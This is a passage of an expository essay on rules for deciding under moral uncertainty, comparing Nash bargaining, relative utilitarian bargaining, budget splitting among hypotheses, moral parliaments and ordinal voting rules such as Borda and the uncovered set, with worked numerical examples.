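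If only A and C are available, the Pareto frontier is a straight line between them. A weighted sum either selects one end of the line or ranks every point on it equally. A product has curved contours, so maximizing it can select a single point between the ends. *Total utilitarianism is fine* notes that, with suitable weights, a product can select any point on the line.

Peitler's formal proof also covers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each hypothesis the same share of its greatest possible gain. His construction starts with a menu that has no lotteries. In one instance, the menu contains every pair of levels between 0 and 1 in which at least one level is no higher than 0.5. With equal weights, the Nash rule selects (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), each with a product of 0.5. Once lotteries are available, it selects only the even mixture of the two, (0.75, 0.75), whose product is 0.5625.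 The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.75). An agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions could become indifferent between its old favourite and some new lottery, but could not come to prefer the lottery.

Peitler's test is lenient because he lets the arbitrator use a different ranking for every menu. But the proof depends on how one extends the two solutions to menus without lotteries, since Nash, Kalai and Smorodinsky all assumed that lotteries were available. The argument about the indivisible item does not have this limitation.

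### When nature tosses the coin

A bargained choice can differ from one that maximizes expected utility even if the agent doesn't randomize. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a choice between options a and b, with two equally likely states of the world and two hypotheses held with equal credence. Each cell below gives the utility on the first hypothesis and then on the second.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Average over states |
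|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| b | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

If we assume for the sake of the example that the two hypotheses share a unit, expected utility over hypotheses is 1.5 for both options, so the agent is indifferent. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash product is √(1.5 × 1.5) = 1.5 for a and √(2 × 1) ≈ 1.41 for b, so the agent chooses a. (The 2019 draft prints 0.58 and 0.5, which are the base-2 logarithms of these products.)

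In either state, however, both a and b give one hypothesis 2 and the other 1. The agent prefers a only while it does not know the state, and would find the two options equally good if it knew, whichever state it was.

Nash bargaining first averages over states within each hypothesis, then takes logarithms, and then averages over hypotheses. Because the logarithm rises more slowly at higher values, a drop from 1.5 to 1 on one hypothesis outweighs a rise from 1.5 to 2 on another with equal credence. The agent is therefore averse to risk about which hypothesis is correct, but its attitude to risk about the facts is whatever each hypothesis already builds into its utilities.

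Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this combination as a defect. Nash bargaining avoids risk in only one respect, though people may like it because it seems cautious. In the river case, a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best level on both hypotheses, (10, 1), and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, (0, 0), has expected levels of 7 and 0.7. These match plan B's levels, so Nash bargaining treats the gamble and plan B as equally good.

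Each hypothesis treats them as equally good, so expected utility over hypotheses does too. The gamble is therefore no reason to prefer expected utility, though it undermines one reason for preferring Nash. Greaves adds that people feel just as inclined to hedge when they are unsure about facts, where the Nash rule gives them no special reason to. The same issue arises when dividing a budget, the application Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) have in mind when they defend a bargaining approach in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*.

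### Is the toss fair to hypotheses?

The best-known defence of the coin toss is that it is fair. The economist Peter Diamond raised it against Harsanyi in 1967. If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, giving it outright to one leaves the other with no chance, while a toss gives each an equal chance. On this view, a decent society should prefer the toss, and independence is the wrong condition to impose on social choice.

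Peitler replies that the toss appeals to us for reasons compatible with independence. People may care about the procedure itself: losing a public toss may hurt less than being passed over, and winning may feel better if the other person had a chance. In that case, a public toss is better for both people than a secret one, and an arbitrator with ordinary preferences can favour it for that reason. A toss is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. To set these reasons aside, he suggests imagining an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret. He takes fairness to mean giving everyone equal consideration, which need not equalize their expected outcomes. He cites the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases.

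Some people will still see value in the secret toss, because Diamond's point was about chances, not feelings. But the fairness argument is much weaker when the claimants are hypotheses, because choosing A outright would not wrong the wildlife hypothesis as it might wrong a person. The fish may have a claim if that hypothesis is true, but if farm output is all that matters, the lottery does not give them a fair share of something the farmers also have a claim to. If one of the hypotheses assigns value to fair procedures, its utilities should include that value.

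Suppose that exactly one of the two river hypotheses is correct and that only A and C are available. Choosing A outright gives the agent a 55 per cent chance of taking the better plan, while the Nash lottery gives it a chance of 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45, or 50.5 per cent. These probabilities don't measure how much worse one mistake may be than the other, but with two options and no common unit, Nash bargaining doesn't measure that either.

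The fairness argument is stronger when credences stand for shares of a population, as they do for Szabo and Modgil. Then the 45 per cent are people who could reasonably complain about a rule that always decided against them.

Others accept the violation of independence and defend it. Scott Garrabrant does so in a series of posts on what he calls geometric rationality, and *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* rebuilds his case in smaller steps. The name comes from the Nash product, which is a weighted geometric mean of the gains, whereas expected utility is a weighted arithmetic mean. One attraction of the geometric mean is that it reconciles two ideas of fairness. If we measure each hypothesis's gains in units of what it gains at the Nash choice, that choice has both the highest credence-weighted sum and the highest minimum. In the river case, the units would be 7 for farms and 0.7 for wildlife,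 so B gives each hypothesis a gain of 1, and no other plan or lottery gives both as much.

The deeper part of the defence is that fairness can depend on what happens in possibilities that never come about. Suppose that only A and C are workable, and that a court has a 60 per cent chance of ordering plan A and will otherwise let the agent choose. An agent that satisfies independence can ignore the court when planning what to do if free to choose. Under Nash bargaining with the disagreement point kept at (0, 0), the ideal overall chance of A is 55 per cent, but the court alone makes it 60, so the agent plans to choose C with certainty if the court leaves it free.

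This can be reasonable between two people, since one of them has already had a good chance of getting everything, but it is harder to justify between hypotheses. If farm output is what matters, the chance that the court might have ordered A does not make C a better choice once the court has declined to. The result also depends on how the agent sets the disagreement point. If the agent recalculates it as the worst levels available given the court's role, (6, 0), the court no longer affects the choice, and the agent goes back to a 55 per cent chance of A when it is free to choose. An agent with the fixed disagreement point may also want to abandon its plan after the ruling, which is a problem for repeated decisions.

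Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention another reason to randomize. If many agents face the same choice and each draws lots, the population will almost certainly divide between the options in about the right proportions. They set this reason aside because it uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem. They would first work out what a single agent should do, and only then ask which procedure works well when many agents follow it.

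### Relative utilitarian bargaining

One can keep scale invariance without the preference for coin tosses. Peitler derives such a rule from six axioms. Three correspond to Nash's Pareto optimality, scale invariance and symmetry, except that symmetry now applies to the set of selected options as a whole. The others are:

- **No benefit of randomization:** an option selected when lotteries are unavailable is still among those selected when they become available.
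- **Convexity:** if lotteries are available and the rule selects two options, it also selects every lottery between them.
- **Weak contraction consistency:** removing unselected options leaves the selection unchanged, provided that each party's highest attainable level also stays the same.

Only one rule satisfies all six axioms. It sets each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at its best available option, then selects the options with the highest sum. The proof for two parties resembles Nash's. Peitler begins with a symmetric menu whose only undominated options are (1, x) and (x, 1), and symmetry requires the rule to select both. When lotteries become available, the two randomization axioms require it to select the whole line between them as well. Any other menu where each party's best level is 1 fits inside a set of this kind and touches the line exactly where the menu's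 own sum is highest, so weak contraction consistency requires the rule to select those points. Scale invariance extends the result to menus measured in other units.

This version gives the parties equal weight. Peitler also characterizes a weighted version by dropping the symmetry axiom and adding a continuity axiom and a form of independence. With credences as the weights, the agent calculates what share of each hypothesis's greatest possible gain an option achieves, multiplies each share by the credence in that hypothesis, and chooses the option with the highest total. In the river case, A scores 0.55, B 0.7 and C 0.45, so the agent chooses B. The next table compares the two rules, with the disagreement point at (0, 0).

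| Menu | Credence in farm hypothesis | Nash bargaining | Relative utilitarian bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.55 | B | B |
| A, B, C | 0.9 | two-thirds A, one-third B | A |
| A, C | 0.55 | 55% A, 45% C | A |
| A, C | 0.5 | even lottery | A, C or any lottery between them |

With all three plans, the relative utilitarian rule selects B over the same range of credences as Nash bargaining, but above 0.7 it switches to A at once instead of gradually. With only A and C, the rule follows the more credible hypothesis. It therefore does no better than Nash bargaining at detecting when a choice is trivial on one view and grave on the other, and in the meat example it would select eating meat.

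Its exchange rate also depends on the menu, but only through the best levels and the disagreement point. On all three of the earlier menus that have best levels of 10 and 1, one unit of wildlife counts for 8.2 units of farm output. Replacing A with A+ doubles the rate. Peitler and Schlag show how to avoid this dependence by rescaling over every possible option, not just those on the menu, but someone then has to decide which options count as possible.

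Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare Nash bargaining mainly with a rule of this kind, which maximizes expected utility after rescaling each theory by its spread. In their 2019 draft, they find that the two deal with dominated options about equally well. They think Nash bargaining is somewhat more resistant to domination by improbable theories with enormous stakes, but they are unsure whether this resistance is desirable. They see two drawbacks in Nash bargaining: it is peculiarly averse to moral risk, and its advice can change when an agent considers two separate decisions together. They tentatively judge it inferior overall. In the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they instead call it an open question which approach is better.

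## Could each hypothesis be given its own share of resources or of the odds?

The rules discussed so far produce one choice from all the hypotheses together. An agent could instead divide its budget, or the probability in a lottery, among the hypotheses. Some philanthropists already do something similar. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, cites Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who recommends putting significant resources behind every worldview one finds plausible.

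### Splitting a budget

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes an investment banker who plans to give most of her earnings to charity. She has credence 0.6 in a hypothesis on which global health is by far the best cause, and 0.4 in one on which helping future generations is best. Giving 60 per cent of the money to global health and 40 per cent to helping future generations seems reasonable. Lloyd reaches this result by imagining a representative for each hypothesis, who owns a share of the money equal to the banker's credence in it and spends that share on the cause that is best under that hypothesis.

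Maximising expected utility across the hypotheses puts the whole budget into one cause. Suppose the two hypotheses share a unit of value, and under each one, money spent on its favoured cause does five times as much good as money spent on the other. If h out of a budget of 100 goes to global health, the value is 100 + 4h under the health hypothesis and 500 − 4h under the other. With a credence of 0.6 in the health hypothesis and 0.4 in the other, the weighted sum is 260 + 0.8h, which is highest when the whole budget goes to health.

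Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar case, in which James must divide a budget between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. They assume utility is linear in spending, so each extra dollar does as much good as the last. Nash bargaining then recommends a split. With the banker's credences and the worst available levels as the disagreement point, the Nash product is largest at h = 60. The banker could instead toss a weighted coin, with a 60 per cent chance of giving everything to health and a 40 per cent chance of giving it all to future generations. The expected utilities are the same as for the split, so Nash bargaining ranks the two equally.

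Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. They suspect that either the utilities are not linear or splitting is no better than backing one cause, and they think expected utility handles the case better. Lloyd is less sure that indifference to the coin is implausible. His approach makes the split the default but still allows the coin, since two risk-neutral representatives would lose nothing by staking their shares on it.

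The two approaches differ more clearly when a hypothesis is averse to risk. Lloyd supposes that the health hypothesis values spending by its square root, so that 36 for certain is as good as a 60 per cent chance of 100. Nash bargaining then gives health about 50 if the disagreement point is the random-dictator lottery, and about 43 if it consists of the worst levels. The property-rights approach still gives health 60. Lloyd sees no reason why a hypothesis's attitude to gambles should affect the division. The complaint is fair, because the banker knows exactly what each donation would do.

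### Gains from trade

Suppose the banker now has 100 to spend this year and 100 next year. This year's money can go to malaria nets or pandemic preparedness, and next year's to pandemic preparedness or climate research. On the health hypothesis, a unit of spending is worth 10 on nets, 2 on preparedness and 1 on climate research. On the future hypothesis, the values are 1, 2 and 10. Lloyd uses these values in an example with equal credences, but here the credences remain 0.6 and 0.4.

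| | Nets | Preparedness | Climate research | Health hypothesis | Future hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 60 | 100 | 40 | 840 | 660 |
| Full trade | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

Without a trade, the future representative spends 40 on preparedness this year, and the health representative spends 60 on it next year. Neither hypothesis rates preparedness highly. Both do better if the future representative lets this year's whole budget go to nets and the health representative lets next year's go to climate research. On the health hypothesis, the difference between this year's two options is eight times as large as the difference between next year's. On the future hypothesis, next year's difference is eight times as large as this year's. Each comparison is within a single hypothesis, so the trade requires no common unit. Lloyd describes similar exchanges of working time for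 money, in which one representative gets more say over the agent's career and the other over its donations.

Many other deals would also leave both representatives better off, so the approach needs a rule for choosing among them. Kaczmarek and colleagues, including Lloyd and Plant, developed the idea and use Nash bargaining with the proportional split as the disagreement point. In this example, it selects the full trade. Lloyd's working paper uses a rule he calls Position Maximin, which considers only the undominated deals that leave no one worse off than without a deal. Each representative's score for a deal is the fraction of these deals that they like no better than it. The rule selects the deal whose lowest score is highest. Here, that deal spends about 11 of next year's budget on preparedness instead of climate research, which gives 1,111 on the health hypothesis and 1,010 on the future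 hypothesis.

Position Maximin uses only each representative's ranking of the deals, so unlike Nash bargaining, it works for hypotheses that violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. But the fractions depend on how we measure the range of possible deals, so Lloyd has to assume that each resource has a privileged measure, such as dollars rather than the logarithm of dollars.

### When one share undoes another

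Proportional division works best when the spending recommended by one hypothesis doesn't affect what matters according to another. But in an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which adding happy people makes the world better, and anti-natalism, on which births are bad. If she divides her savings between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, their effects cancel out.

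In their figures, spending everything on fertility is worth 10 on the first hypothesis and −10 on the second, and contraception has the opposite values. Spending everything on malaria nets is worth 3 on both, while the proportional split is worth 0 on both, so the representatives would agree to fund the nets.

Plant warns that such a deal may fail if the shares are very unequal. If one representative has £1,000 and the other £1, the first may prefer to put up with the opposition. Even then, a smaller deal is possible if the effects are proportional to spending. The second representative's pound cancels the effect of one of the first's, so both gain by moving those two pounds to something they both value.

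Dividing resources is harder when one hypothesis regards another's spending as seriously harmful. In one of Lloyd's examples, two hypotheses have equal credence, and there is a 20 per cent chance that a second budget of 100 will arrive later. If it does, the second representative will want to spend its half on something that the first hypothesis values at −16 per unit. The first representative gives up its preferred use of its entire share of the first budget in exchange for a promise to spend less. This reduces the harmful spending from 50 to about 25 if the second budget arrives.

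So the representative who objects has to give something up, and about half the harm would go ahead anyway. Lloyd compares this to someone who is free to gossip about you unless you buy their silence. This may be reasonable when the disagreement is about priorities, but if a hypothesis implies that an act violates someone's rights, the objection is more than a preference that takes resources to satisfy. Someone who takes that hypothesis seriously may think the objection should restrict what the other representative can do with its share in the first place.

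### Dividing the odds

An agent can't divide a choice between indivisible options the way it can divide a budget. The simplest way to give each hypothesis a proportional share is *random dictatorship*, which makes the choice with the random-dictator lottery instead of keeping the lottery only as a fallback for bargaining. The rule needs no utilities or disagreement point, and misreporting gains a hypothesis little. But it ignores compromises such as plan B in the river example, which is better than the lottery according to both hypotheses.

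Lloyd addresses this by letting the representatives trade before the draw. Each owns a segment of the interval from 0 to 1 whose length equals the credence in its hypothesis. A number is drawn at random, and the representative whose segment contains it chooses. Beforehand, the representatives can exchange segments or agree on an option to be chosen whatever number is drawn. In the river case, both gain by agreeing on plan B. If only A and C are available, they have nothing to agree on, and the draw settles the choice.

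An example from Kaczmarek and colleagues shows why dividing the odds can be better than dividing the resources. Ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns those in the other. Using half the bricks on each shaft kills them all. Doing nothing saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. The agent is equally torn between a hypothesis on which a canary's life is worth as much as a giraffe's and one on which it is worth a quarter as much.

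If the draw decides, one shaft or the other will be blocked, with equal chances. This has an expected value of 15 on the first hypothesis and 7.5 on the second, measured in giraffe lives. Doing nothing is worth 18 and 9, so both representatives would agree to it before the draw. (Kaczmarek and colleagues print 16 and 8, which does not match the numbers of survivors they give.)

When a resource comes in indivisible units, Lloyd makes a separate draw for each unit. With 100 units and credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the first hypothesis would get 60 units on average, and between 50 and 70 about 95 per cent of the time, whereas a single draw would give it all or nothing. As the units become smaller, the result approaches the proportional split.

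Some choices allow no compromise. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine someone with 10 per cent credence that it is best to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90 per cent credence that doing so would violate his rights. They think this person should not push him. But if the representatives have nothing else to trade, a lottery with odds proportional to credence gives a 10 per cent chance of pushing.

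Plant discusses a restaurant meal where the agent has credence 0.4 that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and credence 0.6 that it is permissible. He rejects both a lottery and a plate that is part meat and part salad, because neither accounts for how much is at stake on the first hypothesis. He prefers a deal over time, in which the agent eats the salad now and later does more charity work than the first hypothesis would require. He says the more credible hypothesis could also just get its way, but he expects this to be rare because its representative will want the other's cooperation later. Both the deal and this expectation depend on there being later decisions to bargain about. In a single isolated choice between two options, the representatives have nothing to offer each other, and the rule cannot respond to the stakes.

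### A parliament of hypotheses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a more political version of the idea in 2006 and published a sketch in 2009. The agent imagines a parliament in which each hypothesis has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and does what the parliament would decide after bargaining and voting. The online post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* calls the model under-specified and invites readers to help formalize it. Newberry and Ord (2021) fill in some of the details in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

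"The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty" recommends *proportional-chances voting*. Delegates representing the rival hypotheses first negotiate, and may trade votes on one motion for votes on another or propose new options. Each then casts one vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A majority can't simply ignore a minority, because every vote for another option makes the majority's option less likely to win. Unlike in random dictatorship, delegates may vote for a compromise instead of their favourite.

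Newberry and Ord apply this to Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her parliament has 40 delegates for human welfare, 30 for the welfare of vertebrates, 10 for the welfare of all animals, and 20 for a theory that forbids eating pork. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, since no delegate would strongly object.

But this verdict depends on other decisions. On the human-welfare theory, the curry is the worst of the three meals, though perhaps only slightly. The theory's 40 delegates can get a 40 per cent chance of the pork pie by voting for it. No deal about this dinner alone could give them a reason to switch to the curry, so other delegates would have to offer them something on another motion.

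A lottery may also select an option that hardly anyone supports. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but that the agent then takes the option with the most votes. The delegates can be kept unaware of this because, unlike real politicians, they are imaginary. The proposal preserves the incentive to compromise, but it doesn't protect a minority when no compromise is available. If only plans A and C are available for the river, A wins by 55 votes to 45, as it would if the agent followed its most credible hypothesis.

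### Where do the shares come from?

The property-rights approach starts by giving each hypothesis a share equal to its credence, so it unsurprisingly recommends proportional splits. One may object that this starting point assumes what a theory of moral uncertainty should explain.

The argument for using credences as powers in the Nash product supports part of the assumption. If equally credible hypotheses should get equal shares, and the total for each cause should not depend on how finely we divide the hypotheses, health must get 60 per cent. But this argument takes for granted that hypotheses should have shares at all.

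Lloyd defends giving each hypothesis its own resources by analogy with an economy. Moral uncertainty is troublesome partly because resources are scarce, since a banker with unlimited money could fund both causes fully. In an economy, property rights can give everyone a fair share, and trade can then remove waste. He argues that this gives his approach a principled disagreement point, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would choose theirs by whether the results are satisfactory. Plant argues instead that many people split their resources when they are morally uncertain and think it appropriate, so a theory should at least be able to make sense of this.

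Splitting might just be a bias. Lloyd notes that people offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while those offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put that share into stocks. He replies that his intuition in favour of splitting under moral uncertainty survives reflection much better than any similar intuition about factual uncertainty.

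He also argues that the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Someone who bets on many rolls of a die can expect good and bad luck to average out, which supports maximizing expected utility. But a moral theory that is right about one choice is right about every choice of the same kind, so moral mistakes need not average out. This weakens one argument for expected utility, but it doesn't show that a hypothesis is entitled to a share. A fair share makes sense when several donors with different values have pooled their money. It is less clear why a hypothesis that may be false should be entitled to 40 per cent of one person's budget.

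## How can a hypothesis that only ranks options be given a say?

Random dictatorship uses only the option each hypothesis ranks first, so it can include hypotheses that have no utilities. Nash bargaining requires utilities from every hypothesis, so it would not work in the river example if the wildlife hypothesis were ordinal, even if the farm hypothesis were still cardinal.

We can write the wildlife ranking as 0, 0.7 and 1 for A, B and C, or equally well as 0, 0.1 and 1. With the first set of numbers, Nash bargaining selects B, as before. With the second, a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C is as good as B for farms and better for wildlife, so Nash bargaining selects a lottery between A and C instead. Scale invariance does not prevent this, because it covers only changes to the zero and unit, and here the relative size of the steps has changed. A credence-weighted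 sum has the same problem, because it also needs numbers for those steps.

More investigation may not reveal the right numbers, because there may be none. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Kant's ethics, on which murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition would require some gamble between murder and failing to help to be exactly as good as lying. They think Kant's ethics violates this condition, so we can't use gambles to measure how much worse one act is than another.

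One approach uses voting theory, which has long dealt with rankings that have no common scale. It treats each hypothesis as a voter whose vote has a weight equal to the agent's credence in that hypothesis. This still requires choosing a voting rule that suits an agent unsure what to value.

### Following the favourite

Two simple rules use very little of each ranking. Under *My Favourite Theory*, the agent acts on the most credible hypothesis, and under *My Favourite Option*, it chooses the option most likely to be best. The two rules can select different options if several hypotheses rank the same option first. Splitting the farm hypothesis in half switches the choice under My Favourite Theory from A to C but does not affect the choice under My Favourite Option.

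Critics usually object that both rules ignore how much is at stake on each hypothesis. That objection doesn't apply if every hypothesis is ordinal, so MacAskill and his co-authors need a different one. They imagine Julia, a judge who is confident that a man accused of murder is innocent. If she acquits him now, a crowd outside will riot and kill several people, but a retrial would probably lead to a later acquittal without a riot. She has some credence in each of three moral views.

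| Moral view | Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.35 | guilty | retrial | innocent |
| Common sense | 0.34 | retrial | innocent | guilty |
| Deontology | 0.31 | innocent | retrial | guilty |

Both rules select the guilty verdict, though Julia has credence 0.65 that it is the worst option. She is certain that a retrial is at least second best, and she is almost as confident that a retrial is best as she is that the guilty verdict is best. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that she should order a retrial, and that a rule must depend on more than which option each hypothesis ranks first.

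The case for a retrial holds even if the second-best option is almost as bad as the worst. If Julia compares only the retrial and the guilty verdict, she has credence 0.65 that the retrial is better.

### Comparing options in pairs

*Condorcet methods* use such comparisons. One option beats another if the agent thinks it is more likely to be the better of the two. If an option beats all the others, every Condorcet method selects it. In Julia's case, the retrial beats the guilty verdict by 0.65 to 0.35 and the acquittal by 0.69 to 0.31.

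Sometimes no option beats all the others. In another of the book's cases, a manager must hire a single mother, a well-qualified graduate or a young man from a poor background. He has credence 0.3 in a view that ranks them in that order, 0.3 in one that ranks the graduate first, then the young man, then the mother, and 0.4 in one that ranks the young man first, then the mother, then the graduate. The mother beats the graduate by 0.7 to 0.3, the graduate beats the young man by 0.6 to 0.4, and the young man beats the mother by 0.7 to 0.3.

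Condorcet methods differ in how they handle such cycles. The Simpson–Kramer method selects the option whose largest pairwise defeat is smallest, which here is the young man. This seems right, since the three rankings are rotations of one another and the ranking that puts him first has the most credence.

MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless reject the whole family because its methods can violate a condition they call *Updating Consistency*. Under this condition, if an agent becomes more confident in one hypothesis and reduces its other credences in proportion, the result should not become worse according to that hypothesis. The condition matters more here than in an election, where the electorate seldom changes during the count, because an agent should change its credences whenever it meets a good argument.

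In their counterexample, a commander named Jane must take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction, bomb an ammunition factory, launch no strike, or arm her soldiers much more heavily. The table shows her credences before and after she hears new arguments for the last view.

| Moral view | Before | After | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5/16 | 5/20 | hospital, factory, no strike, arms |
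| Partialist consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | arms, hospital, factory, no strike |
| Mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | arms, hospital, no strike, factory |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | 4/20 | factory, no strike, arms, hospital |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | 1/16 | 5/20 | no strike, arms, factory, hospital |

At first, the Simpson–Kramer method selects arms, whose worst defeat is by 10/16 to 6/16. After the change, it selects the factory, whose worst defeats are by 11/20 to 9/20, even though the view that gained credence ranks arms above the factory. Condorcet methods in general have this fault. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that they all violate the corresponding condition for voters.

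### The Borda rule

MacAskill and colleagues recommend the *Borda rule* instead. Under each hypothesis, an option gets one point for every available option it beats, and its points are multiplied by the credence in that hypothesis. The sum across hypotheses is the option's Borda score, and the agent chooses the option with the highest score. In Julia's case, the retrial scores 1.34, the acquittal 0.96 and the guilty verdict 0.70. In the hiring case, the young man scores 1.1, the mother 1.0 and the graduate 0.9.

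In Jane's case, the rule first selects the hospital, with a score of 1.69 against 1.5 for arms. After the change, it selects arms, with 1.6 against 1.35 for the hospital. The view that gained credence ranks arms far above the hospital, so the new choice is better according to that view.

The general argument for the rule has three steps.

1. Among the voting rules in common use, only *scoring rules* satisfy Updating Consistency. A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each position in a ranking and adds up the points, weighted by credence.
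2. My Favourite Option is also a scoring rule, with one point for first place and none for the others. To exclude it, require that each position be worth more than the next.
3. Require also that if, for every pair of options, the agent thinks each equally likely to be the better one, all the options tie. This condition is called Cancellation, and Peyton Young proved in 1974 that Borda is the only scoring rule that satisfies it.

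Cancellation is the most doubtful of these requirements. If the two river hypotheses had equal credence, cancellation would make all three plans tie, but many people would prefer B because it cannot be the worst. MacAskill and his co-authors describe that preference as the ordinal counterpart of risk aversion. They favor risk neutrality about value when it can be measured, so they think an agent should be risk-neutral here too.

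If a ranking can contain ties, the count needs a small change. An option's score for a hypothesis becomes the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, so each hypothesis's scores add up to zero with or without ties. When no ranking has ties, this selects the same option as the simple count. A hypothesis that is indifferent between all the options gives each a score of zero and so has no influence, whereas the same hypothesis would make the Nash product zero.

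The book later changes how it treats ties. On a menu of four options, a strict ranking gives scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, while a ranking with two options tied at the top and two at the bottom gives 2, 2, −2 and −2. The average distance from zero is 2 in both cases, but the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 5 for the first ranking and 4 for the second. MacAskill and colleagues argue that equal variance is the better measure of equal influence, so they would multiply the tied scores by about 1.12 to raise their variance to 5.

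This correction can become very large. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney describes a case with a million options, in which ten ordinal hypotheses all rank the same hundred above the rest. Nine of the hypotheses rank the remaining 999,900 strictly, and the tenth is indifferent between them. Equalizing the variances then multiplies the tenth hypothesis's scores by about 58 relative to the others', which gives it far more influence over the choice among the top hundred. With credence 0.01, its total weight would be about 0.58 against 0.99 for the other nine, so they could still outvote it if they agreed, contrary to Tarsney's claim that it would get its favourite even at that credence. But indifference between hopeless options is a poor reason to give a hypothesis any more influence.

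### What Borda discards in the river case

In the river example, plan A beats two plans under the farm hypothesis and none under the wildlife hypothesis, so it scores 0.55 × 2 = 1.1. Plan B beats one plan under each hypothesis and scores 1.0, and plan C scores 0.9. Borda therefore selects A, whereas Nash bargaining selects B.

Both hypotheses place B 70 per cent of the way from their worst plan to their best, but Borda uses only the rankings, so B would get the same score if both placed it at 99 per cent, or at 1 per cent. When two hypotheses rank three options in opposite orders, the middle option always scores exactly 1 and can never win outright. Borda then selects the top option of the more credible hypothesis, so a slight drop in credence in the farm hypothesis, from just above 0.5 to just below, switches the choice from A to C. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023)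 urges caution in using Borda partly because it is so hard to form credences well.

MacAskill and colleagues would not use Borda when both hypotheses are cardinal, so this is no objection to Borda as they intend it. They discuss a similar case, in which a compromise is 90 per cent of the way up on both of two equally credible hypotheses, and conclude that Borda wastes information the hypotheses contain. If both river hypotheses were ordinal, there would be no fact about how far up B is on either, and choosing A would be harder to criticize.

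### Does Borda assume equal steps?

If plan B were halfway from worst to best on both hypotheses, relative utilitarian bargaining would give the three plans totals of 0.55, 0.5 and 0.45, which are half their Borda scores. Borda therefore ranks the plans as if each hypothesis's utilities were evenly spaced from one rank to the next.

Tarsney objects that this adds something to an ordinal hypothesis that the hypothesis does not contain. The ranking gives no reason to prefer equal steps to any others, and the choice affects the result. Suppose the best plan gets 2 points, the middle plan s points and the worst plan none. Then B scores s and A scores 1.1. Borda's value of s = 1 selects A, but any value above 1.1 and below 2 selects B and still respects both rankings.

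Defenders of Borda have a good reply. We can define the rule without putting numbers on the steps. For each pair of options, we subtract the credence that the second is better from the credence that the first is better, and an option's total is the sum of its leads over the others. In the river case, A leads both B and C by 0.1, so its total is 0.2. B trails A by 0.1 and leads C by 0.1, so its total is zero, and C's total is −0.2. This ranks the options exactly as the Borda scores do, but it uses only credences, which are cardinal anyway.

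Adding up the leads still assumes equality, but now between comparisons, so a lead over C counts as much as a lead over B. *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring, 2018) describes a broad class of rules that average an option's support over comparisons with other options, and Borda is the member that weights all comparisons equally. Equal weights are a natural default for an agent with no reason to treat one comparison as more important than another, but someone still has to choose them, because the hypotheses themselves do not require them.

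Another defence of Borda is less useful here because it relies on strength of preference. Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another. He weakens it just enough to allow this, and shows that only Borda satisfies the weaker condition together with several others that most voting rules satisfy. A voter who ranks ten candidates between two others probably does have a strong preference between those two. But Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, points out that moral theories may be ordinal by nature, which would make psychological strength of preference irrelevant. If a hypothesis has no strengths of preference, the number of options it ranks between two others cannot be evidence of them.

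### The uncovered set

For ordinal hypotheses, Tarsney proposes a Condorcet method called the *McKelvey uncovered set*. It uses only the winner of each pairwise comparison. One option *covers* another if it beats both that option and everything that option beats. The agent may choose any option that no other option covers. *Uncovered Sets* (Duggan 2011) distinguishes three main definitions of covering, which differ only when some pairs of options tie.

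Jane's decision shows how this works.

| Option | Beats, before the change | Beats, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | factory, no strike | factory, no strike |
| Factory | no strike, arms | no strike |
| No strike | arms | arms |
| Arms | hospital | hospital, factory |

Before the change, the factory covers "no strike" because it beats both "no strike" and arms, the only option that "no strike" beats. The hospital does not cover the factory, because the factory beats arms and the hospital does not. Jane may therefore choose the hospital, the factory or arms. After the change, the factory no longer beats arms, so the hospital covers the factory, and "no strike" is no longer covered. Jane may now choose the hospital, "no strike" or arms.

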